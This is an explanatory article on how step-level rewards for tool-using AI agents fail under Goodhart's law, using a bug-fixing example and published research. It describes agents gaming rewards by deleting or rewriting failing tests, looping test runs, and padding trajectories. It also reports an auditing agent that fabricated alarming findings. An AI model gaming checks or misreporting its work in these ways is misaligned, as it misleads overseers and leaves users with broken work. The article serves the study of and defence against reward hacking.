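# Goodhart failures of step-level rewards for AI agents

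## What step-level rewards are and why they are proxies

A step-level reward is a score that developers give to one action of an AI agent during training, alongside or in place of a score for the finished job. Such rewards are part of reinforcement learning, in which a system makes scored attempts at a task and an algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use step-level rewards for agents built on large language models, which browse the web, call tools or write software over dozens of actions before anyone can judge the result. These rewards can speed up learning, but training can also raise the scores while the work gets no better, or gets worse.

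For example, an agent might have to fix a bug in a program. It can read files, edit them and run a set of visible tests. The developers keep a second set of tests hidden. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the hidden tests pass at the end, and 0.1 each time it runs the visible tests along the way.

The agent's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing the next action. Here the policy is the language model itself, which takes in everything that has happened so far and produces the next action. A *step* is one unit of work that the developers can score separately, such as opening a file or running the tests; in other systems it may be a turn of conversation or a line of reasoning. The whole sequence of steps and observations in one attempt, from the bug report to the final submission, is a *trajectory*. The 1 for passing the hidden tests is an *outcome reward*, which comes once, at the end, for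 the result. The 0.1 is a *step reward*, also called a process reward. An attempt with $n$ runs of the visible tests earns

$$R = O + 0.1\,n, \qquad O \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $O$ is the outcome reward.

The developers want a program that works on the inputs its users will give it, with no new bugs elsewhere. This is the *true objective*. Nobody can compute it inside a training loop, so developers reward the agent based on signals they can compute instead, called *proxies*. Both reward terms, the 1 and the 0.1, are proxies, but the 1 is much closer to the true objective.

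### Why developers add them

An outcome reward is a single number for a whole trajectory, so it doesn't show which steps earned it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it gets worse as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering setup the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). If an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, an outcome reward alone gives that call and the dozens of sound actions after it the same penalty.

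Real trajectories mix correct and incorrect steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents as correct, neutral or incorrect. In failed attempts, between 25.5% and 64.3% of the steps were correct, depending on the set of tasks. In successful attempts, 3.8% to 14.0% were incorrect. An outcome reward applied equally to every step therefore punishes a lot of sound work and reinforces some mistakes. The labels probably understate the amount of sound work, because the experts marked every step that depended on an earlier error as incorrect until the agent recovered.

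The other reason for step rewards lies in how many of these agents learn. To tell a good attempt from an ordinary one, a training algorithm needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on the task. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network for this, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of attempts at the same task and takes their average reward as the baseline. The *advantage* of attempt $i$ is then

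$$A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G),$$

which *DeepSeekMath* also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable next time, a negative one less probable. For four attempts at the bug, without the division, the numbers look like this:

| Group of four attempts | Rewards | Mean | Advantages |
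|---|---|---|---|
| One fixes the bug | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| All fail | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All succeed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All fail, with 0.1 per visible-test run (3, 1, 0 and 0 runs) | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | +0.2, 0, −0.1, −0.1 |

In the second and third groups, every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no gradient for updating the policy. The computation used for each group's four attempts is wasted. This is common on hard tasks. At a success rate of 10%, four independent attempts all have the same outcome about 66% of the time.

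It is common on easy tasks as well: *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of tasks on which every attempt succeeds keeps growing as training goes on. Its remedy is to keep sampling and throw the uniform groups away. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out the price of that remedy. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of attempts before a group contains both a success and a failure is

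$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1,$$

which is 3 at $p = 0.5$, about 10 at $p = 0.1$ and 100 at $p = 0.01$. When one attempt runs to 100,000 tokens, a hundred of them for one usable comparison is a strong reason to look for a denser signal.

When all the outcomes are equal, they cancel, and the step reward becomes the entire training signal. In the last row of the table, the first attempt fixed nothing, but training will make everything in it more probable because the agent ran the tests three times.

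The small size of 0.1 doesn't help much either, because *DeepSeekMath*'s division by the standard deviation rescales each group. The best failed attempt in the last row gets an advantage of about 1.6, while the one attempt in the first row that fixed the bug gets about 1.7.

Adding the 0.1s to the total also doesn't improve credit assignment, because every step of the first attempt, including the bad edits, gets the same advantage. To credit individual steps, developers have to apply the scores separately to each step. A second version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does this by normalising the step scores across the whole group and giving each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) points out that ToolRL, which scores the tool names and arguments an agent chooses, instead combines the results into one number per trajectory. The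 reward then covers more of the agent's behaviour, but each part of the trajectory still receives the same signal.

### From mathematics to tool-using agents

Researchers developed step-by-step scoring of language models in mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into lines that a reader can check one by one. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome feedback with step feedback on grade-school problems and found similar final accuracy. An OpenAI team then argued for step feedback in a much larger study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The team collected about 800,000 human labels on the individual steps of 75,000 solutions and used them to train a *process reward model* (PRM), which gives each step a score. When the PRM picked the best of many candidate solutions to each problem, the system solved 78.2% of a 500-problem subset of MATH, a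 benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. On recent exam questions from outside the training data, selecting solutions with the PRM gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers.

Lightman and colleagues attributed the advantage of step supervision to credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so knowing that a solution failed adds little, while a step label shows where it went wrong. They also argued that step supervision is inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that humans endorse, rather than using the outcome as a proxy for it.

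That argument depends on the quality of the step labels, which the experiment tested only to a limited extent. The team did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the PRM ranked the output of a fixed model and no policy adapted to its scores. The PRM's good ranking is therefore weaker evidence than it may look for how the same scores behave as a training target.

Step-level rewards were later applied to agents, whose steps are harder to label. A line of algebra is right if it follows from the previous one, but opening a configuration file while looking for a bug isn't right or wrong in that sense. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's action has to be judged by estimating eventual outcomes. Fan and colleagues stress that mistakes can also be permanent, since an agent can't always undo deleting a file or sending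 an email.

Early reinforcement learning systems for tool use, such as Search-R1 and ToRL, relied on a single outcome reward. Step-level reward models for agents followed, including Web-Shepherd, which learned from annotated web trajectories, and AgentPRM (2025), which scores the promise and progress of each step. By November 2026, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) was using step scores from a general-purpose model that had not been trained to score steps. Zhang counts 56 core credit-assignment methods up to July 2026, of which 31 deal wholly or partly with agents and 21 with pure reasoning.

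### Where the scores come from

Each source of step scores measures something definite, and in no case is it the true objective.

Human labels measure whether a trained reader approves of a step, and even careful readers can approve steps that make little progress. Early in their data collection, Lightman and colleagues built solutions one approved step at a time, and many stalled in long runs of "neutral" steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress. Labels also vary between readers. The two experts who labelled each agent trajectory for Fan and colleagues initially disagreed on about one step in nine.

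Developers can also score a step using repeated rollouts instead of a reader's judgment. They let a policy finish the job several times from the point just after the step and record how often it succeeds. If two of eight continuations fix the bug when started before the agent opens a certain file, and four of eight do when started afterwards, opening the file gets a credit of 0.25. *TRACE* (2026) similarly credits each tool call with the change in estimated value from one call to the next. The success rate estimates the chance that a particular policy will earn the outcome reward from that point.

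Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish "value" labels, which reflect a step's effect on the odds of a right final answer, from "correctness" labels, because a logically correct step may not raise those odds. Value labels also inherit any flaw in the outcome check. For agents, they depend on restoring the environment, including its files, to its exact state at that step before each continuation, which replaying the conversation text doesn't do.

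A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict the label a step would have received from humans or rollouts. It takes little compute to run and can score steps nobody has labelled. But it is a less direct measure of the target than the labels are, because it adds its own prediction errors to any errors in them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on such scores can exploit their systematic flaws.

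A language-model judge needs no special training. Developers prompt an existing model to grade each step, often against a written rubric. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for research agents, the judge rates how much new support each tool turn adds for each rubric item, given the evidence already collected. Such a score measures how the record of a step looks to another model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the known weaknesses of these judges: sensitivity to the order of the candidates, a bias towards longer answers, and poor reliability on complex factual tasks. When Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as step graders, the models tended to give positive labels and had trouble distinguishing harmless exploration from error.

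Hand-written rules measure whether a step matches a pattern. The 0.1 reward in the bug-fixing example comes from such a rule. It depends only on the command, so the agent receives it whether the visible tests all pass or all fail.

Environment checks measure the state of the world after the step, such as whether the program compiles or how many visible tests now pass. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* derives its checks from the declared input and output types of each operation, so it needs no labels and makes no predictions. Such a check can be exact about the property it tests, but it covers nothing else, so a program with the right types may still compute the wrong answer.

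Zhang's survey classifies critics (learned estimates of future reward), PRMs and judges as proxies until someone calibrates them against what actually happens when an agent continues from the step or takes a different one. Of the 42 methods the survey examined in full, 32 explicitly address the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps, more than address any other difficulty on its list.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

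A proxy may track its target well until people act on it. In a 1975 talk on monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, the economist Charles Goodhart suggested that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is ...". He called this a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. It became Goodhart's law, which most people now know in a later, blunter wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, uses the 1975 wording and lists four mechanisms behind the law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial).

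The 0.1 reward for running tests is based on a regularity of this kind. Suppose developers notice that successful agents run the visible tests more often than unsuccessful ones, probably because agents run the tests to check whether a serious edit worked. Once the developers reward test runs, an agent can earn the reward by running tests without editing anything. The reward changes the behavior that produced the correlation.

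*Reward hacking* means raising a proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective, though formal definitions are narrower. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected total while lowering the expected true reward. If the agent may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and the question is whether training will reach policies where the proxy and the true reward diverge. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to that question, in which reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under a base policy.

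The two definitions classify some cases differently. An agent that fixes as many bugs as before but runs the tests nine extra times per attempt is hacking the reward in the broad sense. It does not meet the definition in *Correlated Proxies* unless the true reward penalizes the wasted computation, because otherwise the true reward has not fallen. An agent that stops editing code and only runs tests meets both definitions.

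Step rewards add to this danger partly by increasing the number of reward components. Yang and colleagues observe that each extra component gives the policy another thing to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. The density of step rewards therefore makes hacking easier, even though it also solves the problem of uniform groups.

### Three gaps

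Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward. In step-level training there are two proxies, and so three gaps. Write $S$ for the step score of an attempt, $O$ for its outcome reward and $T$ for its worth under the true objective, all on one scale. Then

$$T - S = (T - O) + (O - S).$$

The last term, between step reward and outcome reward, is the easiest to see because both numbers are in the training logs. An agent that runs the visible tests ten times and submits a broken program receives 1.0 in step rewards and 0 for the outcome. In a subtler case, Fan and colleagues found that the agent with the lowest success rate of their five had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up on difficult tasks before making many mistakes. Rewarding the share of correct steps would encourage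 agents to give up early.

There is a gap between the outcome reward and the true objective, $T - O$, when the hidden tests pass but the program is still wrong. The agent may have written special cases for the inputs it expected, or broken a feature that no test covers. Wang and colleagues argue that programmatic checkers are narrow despite seeming objective, because they reward a checkable answer regardless of how the agent reached it. The same gap exists in mathematics. Lightman and colleagues trained some small reward models on final-answer checks and others on their large PRM's labels for whole solutions. The second group was noticeably better at selecting correct solutions, which the team attributed to final-answer checks accepting solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

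The gap that matters to the user is $T - S$, and neither of the other two gaps alone determines it, because the errors can cancel. Suppose an agent's patch passes the hidden tests but corrupts data in a case they miss, so that $O = 1$ and $T = 0$. A careful reviewer disliked most of the steps and gave them $S = 0.2$. This step score is far from the outcome reward but close to the true value, so retraining it to agree with the outcome would make it worse. Scores from rollouts estimate the outcome reward, so they can match it almost perfectly and miss all the same failures. A high correlation between step scores and task success is therefore evidence about $O - S$ only. To learn about the other two gaps, someone has to examine the finished programs by a standard other than the hidden tests.

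Theoretical work often assumes a setting where these problems don't arise. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as access to the true reward of every step, and outcome supervision as access to the sum of those rewards. Under these definitions, step scores always agree with the outcome, and the two kinds of supervision differ only in how much detail the learner receives. The bug-fixing agent's rewards don't have that structure. A test run earns 0.1 without completing a tenth of the repair, and the agent can keep earning that reward until it runs out of steps.

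## How training pressure separates a proxy from its target

Running the visible tests was a fair sign of a good attempt until the developers began to reward it. Proxies can stop tracking their targets in other ways too. Some of these failures only waste training, while others leave the agent worse than it was before training. The usual classification, published by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in 2018, divides Goodhart's law into four forms.

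### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the proxy tracks the true value imperfectly, so selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In the bug-fixing case, if a learned model scores each of the agent's edits, the top-scoring edits will include both good ones and ordinary ones that the model happened to overrate.

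*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relationship between proxy and target holds over the usual range but breaks down outside it. Developers might notice that agents fix more bugs when they open more files before editing, and add a small reward for each file opened. In their data, agents opened between two and fifteen files. An agent that opens 300 will fill its context window (the text a language model can take in at once) with irrelevant code. *Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as training pressure rises, so a small trial run may give no warning.

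*Causal* Goodhart occurs when proxy and target are correlated but raising the proxy does not improve the target. The 0.1 reward for running the visible tests is an example, since a serious edit leads to both test runs and success. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same problem with answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers of the same quality.

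*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises *adversarial* Goodhart as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. If the step reward depends on how many visible tests pass, the bug-fixing agent can delete the failing tests or rewrite them to expect the wrong output. Training can produce this behaviour without any intent, despite the word "adversarial". If the agent once deletes a failing test by mistake and the score goes up, the next update makes deletion more likely.

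Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their own experiments, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy. They warned that their results might not hold once models could. A recent case looks much closer to manipulation. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an agent to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour over many turns. They first scored each investigation separately, either for how concerning its findings were or for identifying a planted behaviour. Under both scores, the agent learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Training was more robust when a judge compared two investigations of the same target, although the researchers also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms low. All these rewards were based on whole investigations,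 so the failure is not limited to step rewards.

### Ordinary noise and heavy-tailed error

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Write $T$ for the true value of a step, $\varepsilon$ for the scorer's error and $S = T + \varepsilon$ for the score. If $T$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed around 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}\, s.$$

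With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a score of 3 predicts a true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. A higher score always predicts a higher true value, so more selection keeps raising the expected true value, but by half as much as it raises the expected score. If both variances are 1 and an algorithm picks the highest-scoring of 100 edits, its choice has an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected true value of about 1.8. Choosing by true value would give an expected true value of about 2.5.

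*Embedded Agency* remarks that this form seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the discount. But the discount changes the ranking only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, an edit that scores 3 with error variance 3 has an expected true value of 0.75, which is less than the 1.0 expected from an edit that scores 2 with error variance 1.

The result changes if large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values beyond $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Suppose $T$ is still normal with variance 1, but the error has density $2/\big(\pi(1+x^2)^2\big)$, a rescaled Student's t distribution that also has variance 1. Errors above 10 then occur about once in 5,000 steps, while a normal error would exceed 10 less than once in $10^{22}$ steps.

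| Score | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

A developer who had seen only modest scores, such as 3, could not tell whether the error was normal or heavy-tailed. If the error is normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value and an error of about 5 each. An enormous error on an ordinary step is a far more likely cause if the error has a heavy tail.

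Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value approaches its average without selection as an algorithm accepts only higher and higher scores. If the error is independent but has a very light tail, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the distinction depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

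### Why a penalty for drift may not help

Developers often try to contain scoring errors by penalising a policy for moving away from the model it started as. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution $P$ over behaviours and a starting distribution $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

and training maximises the expected score minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the scorer is accurate on behaviour like the starting model's, so a policy that stays close will stay in the region where its scores mean something.

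Kwa and colleagues show that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the starting model can fail when the scoring error is heavy-tailed, because the policy can exploit very large errors while hardly changing its distribution. Suppose that one in a billion of the starting model's attempts triggers a scoring error of 1,000. Training raises the frequency of such attempts to one in 200 and keeps the relative frequencies of all other attempts the same. The average score rises by 5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.07 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If errors of a million occur once in $10^{18}$ attempts, exploiting them instead can raise the average by 5 with a divergence of about 0.00014 nats. With a normally distributed error of variance 1, raising the average error by 5 would require a divergence of at least 12.5 nats.

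In the heavy-tailed case, 199 out of 200 attempts look the same as before training. The drift penalty stays near zero and the average score rises sharply, but the agent fixes no more bugs than before.

The theorem's proof for language models assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the reward depends only on the final state. A chatbot's text meets both conditions because each new token extends the text and the reward is based on the finished answer. An agent's tools may return random results, and the agent can't choose to get lucky results more often. The theorem therefore applies to agents most directly where they control the high-scoring behaviour, such as rewriting a test file.

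Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, though one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences, but using the best one in 1% of responses would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They still conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked. Their guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and they think real errors probably are not.

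A bounded reward rules out this failure, and most step scores are bounded, whether they are a fixed 0.1 or a PRM's estimate between 0 and 1. But the bound applies to each step, so the total can still grow with the number of steps. Bounded scores also remain open to the other forms of Goodhart's law, since an agent can earn 0.1 for each of many steps that only look correct, without making a single extreme error.

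### Hackable proxies

Determining the tail of the error requires some knowledge of how scores go wrong. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any proxy could be safe regardless of how training proceeds. The bug-fixing agent's reward is hackable in their sense, because changing the policy can raise the reward while the agent fixes fewer bugs. A policy that fixes half its bugs and runs the tests once per attempt earns 0.6 on average, while one that fixes 30% and runs the tests five times per attempt earns 0.8.

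When policies can randomise freely, a proxy that doesn't score them all equally is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. Total reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward has a direction in which behaviour improves fastest. If the proxy's direction differs at all from the true reward's, a policy that can adjust its probabilities freely can make a small change that raises one reward and lowers the other.

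Their example of a cleaning robot shows that whether a proxy can be hacked depends on this freedom. A household values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards the robot only for the attic and bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the proxy is unhackable: it sometimes gives a better and a worse choice the same reward, but it never ranks the worse one higher. If the robot can also randomise, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Always cleaning the attic and nothing else earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9.

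Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the result with a corrected condition on how the policies differ. This exception is little help for language models, because their probabilities vary continuously. Considering only policies that are already close to the best under the proxy doesn't help either, because that set still allows small changes in every direction.

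Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach the offending pair of policies. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so a hackable proxy doesn't always cause harm. The test in *Correlated Proxies* checks only whether optimising the proxy takes the true reward below that of a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this test as less strict. Under either definition, the outcome in practice depends on the path training takes.

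### Why the true reward rises and then falls

As training optimises a proxy, performance on the target often rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues published the best-known early measurement of this pattern for language models in 2022. They used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judgment, trained a second on its ratings, and optimised a language model against the second. The gold score rose and then fell as the language model moved further from its starting point. The fall was less steep when the proxy reward model was larger or trained on more data. These experiments scored finished answers rather than an agent's steps, and they used far weaker models than today's.

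*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) gives a geometric explanation. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction through that solid. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it meets a face. The policy then has to slide along the face, which can take it away from the true objective.

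Suppose a bug-fixing agent divides its steps between editing, running tests and idling, for instance by reopening a file it has just read. Editing is truly worth 3, testing 1 and idling 0, but the step reward gives 1 for editing and 2 for testing.

| Point in training | Editing | Testing | Idling | Step reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| No idle steps left | 30% | 70% | 0% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
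| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At first, the fastest way for the agent to raise the step reward is to replace idle steps with test runs, which also raises the true reward. Once the idle steps are gone, the agent can add test runs only by replacing editing steps. The step reward then keeps rising, but more slowly, and the true reward drops below its starting value, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

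Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards as the angle between their directions, after removing any part that no policy can affect. If the angle between the proxy and the target is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, following the proxy always raises the target reward at first. Each time training reaches another face of the solid, the target reward may start to fall, and a larger angle makes this more likely. The proxy reward also rises less per unit of changed behaviour as training continues.

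Their early-stopping rule uses that shrinking gain. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle the developers think possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{change in occupancy measure}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction. In the example the angle is about 71 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1.34. The gain is 1.41 while the agent gives up idle steps and 0.71 once it starts giving up edits, so the rule stops at the turn. If the developers had assumed an angle of at most 25 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.60 and training would have continued to the end.

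The team tested the theory on small artificial environments, mostly grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every one of those declines, but it is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any true reward within the assumed angle might suffer, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Because these percentages come from randomly generated problems, they are weak evidence of how often a language-model agent would fail. For such an agent, the occupancy measure covers an enormous number of possible transcripts, so developers could only estimate it roughly from sampled attempts.

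### Capability and the traits that training selects

A more capable agent can optimize a proxy further, which suggests limiting capability as well as training time. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for an agent that knows its environment and chooses the best policy for a fixed proxy. Their proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes rather than the actions that produced them.

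One analysis measures, in bits, how much the proxy conveys about the designer's true preferences. Any message from which someone could construct the proxy must be at least that many bits long. Under the analysis's conditions, a highly capable agent needs a proxy that conveys an impractically large number of bits to avoid catastrophe, defined as performance below a threshold that even an agent with no knowledge of its environment could meet. Random or simple behaviour is safe in this model because it isn't competent enough to do much damage. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

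One example is an agent that maintains software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, it will struggle to get a single change accepted. An extremely capable agent that maximises a score based on outages and simulation tests could raise that score in ways nobody had thought to rule out.

The theorem covers a reward for each visible test that passes, because its "outcome" can be a whole sequence of observations, including test logs. It doesn't cover rewards based on a judge's approval of an action regardless of its consequences. Marklund and colleagues call such rewards deontological and give imitation of human actions as an example. These rewards can still be unsafe, since a judge can approve of bad actions. The theorem also describes a limiting case, in which an agent optimises a fixed proxy perfectly. Present agents don't optimise perfectly, and their developers can revise the reward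 when they notice a problem.

Real training changes habits gradually, and some habits spread faster than others. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research describe quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They call their framework Trait Selection Decomposition and tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

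The simplest model of selection, borrowed from evolutionary biology, already explains why a bad habit can appear suddenly. If a fraction $p$ of attempts show a habit, and those attempts earn $\Delta$ more reward on average than the rest, the habit spreads at a rate proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

When an agent deletes failing tests 1% of the time, the habit spreads about 25 times more slowly than at 50%. A developer who reads a few dozen transcripts early in training may see no deletions. The formula also includes the reward difference but not its cause, so a habit can spread because it accompanies good work, even if it contributes nothing.

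Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and produces it, is one such strategy, whereas a trick for one type of test file works only when that type comes up. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to arrive at the same hypothesis, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

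Evidence on whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is mixed so far. An experiment listed in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* found in July 2026 that production reinforcement learning did increase it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted to replicate this result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Step rewards might strengthen the tendency, because each new environment has its own scoring rules for the model to work out. This is a conjecture, because both experiments compared different amounts of training, not denser rewards with sparser ones.

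### What agents add

The results of Skalse and Karwowski apply directly to step rewards because both define the total reward as a sum of rewards for single actions in single states. Kwa and Gao both study scores for complete responses. The important difference for an agent is that its actions determine which situations it meets next.

Training a chatbot to answer single questions can change only its answers, but training an agent can also change the situations it meets later in a task. If the bug-fixing agent edits a configuration file at turn 5, everything it sees from turn 6 onwards may be different, and so may the steps the scorer has to evaluate. Karwowski and colleagues note that optimising against a learned reward shifts the data, so a reward that was accurate on its training distribution may not be accurate on the behaviour it induces.

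Suppose a step scorer is accurate except after the agent has changed the test configuration, when it overrates each step by 0.5. If 0.1% of the starting model's steps occur in that situation, a check of 10,000 steps would include about ten overrated ones, which would raise the average score by only 0.0005. But because those steps get too much reward, training increases the behaviour that leads to them. If the trained agent spends 40% of its steps there, the average overrating is 0.2, or 400 times what the check found, even though the scorer hasn't changed. The scorer's accuracy on old trajectories was an average over situations that the trained agent now visits in different proportions. For the same reason, a verifier's overall selection error may be a poor guide to the damage it will do.

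A KL penalty on actions controls this shift only loosely. If the starting model would edit the configuration at turn 5 with probability 5%, a policy that always does so incurs a KL penalty of about 3 nats for that decision. If it then acts as the starting model would from there, the penalty may not grow, even though the rest of the trajectory consists of situations that used to be rare. Kwa and colleagues cite a proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to penalise changes in the states a policy visits instead of changes in its actions. This addresses the mismatch, but Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed errors also applies to KL penalties on states.

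Agents can also create situations that nobody could have collected beforehand. The bug-fixing agent writes files, comments and log messages, and a scorer that reads the transcript will read those too. A developer can test the scorer on thousands of trajectories from the starting model without including any comments like those the trained agent will learn to write. To find out how the scorer handles such comments, the developer needs trajectories collected from the agent during training and a way to judge them that doesn't rely on the same scorer.

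## How adding up step scores rewards loops and padding

The bug-fixing agent earns a reward of 1 for a fix and 0.1 for each run of the visible tests. It earns 1.3 if it runs the tests three times and fixes the bug, but 2.0 if it runs them twenty times and fixes nothing.

Suppose an agent has 50 steps and earns 0.1 for each test run and 1 for fixing the bug. If it only runs tests, it earns 5.0. If it fixes the bug and then runs tests until its steps run out, it gains 1 but loses 0.1 for each step it spends reading or editing. When the bug takes more than ten of those steps, the agent scores highest by leaving it unfixed and only running tests. Cutting the test-run bonus to 0.01 raises the threshold to 100 steps, which is enough for short tasks but not for the longest ones, where developers most want step rewards.

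*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that in any task that can end, bonuses that repeat at every step can favour long trajectories or delay the ending. A bonus the agent can collect only once doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which policy scores best. Suppose fixing a bug earns 1 and opening a certain file earns 0.5 once. A policy that always opens the file and fixes 30% of bugs earns 0.8 on average, while a policy that never opens it and fixes 70% earns 0.7.

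Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, study a controller that chooses which kind of operation a language model performs next, such as retrieving, drafting, checking, revising or submitting. They prove that a bonus for one type of action can change the best policy. Rewarding checks or revisions may therefore produce unnecessary ones. They trained their controller only on the quality of the final result.

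### Early cases in simulators and games

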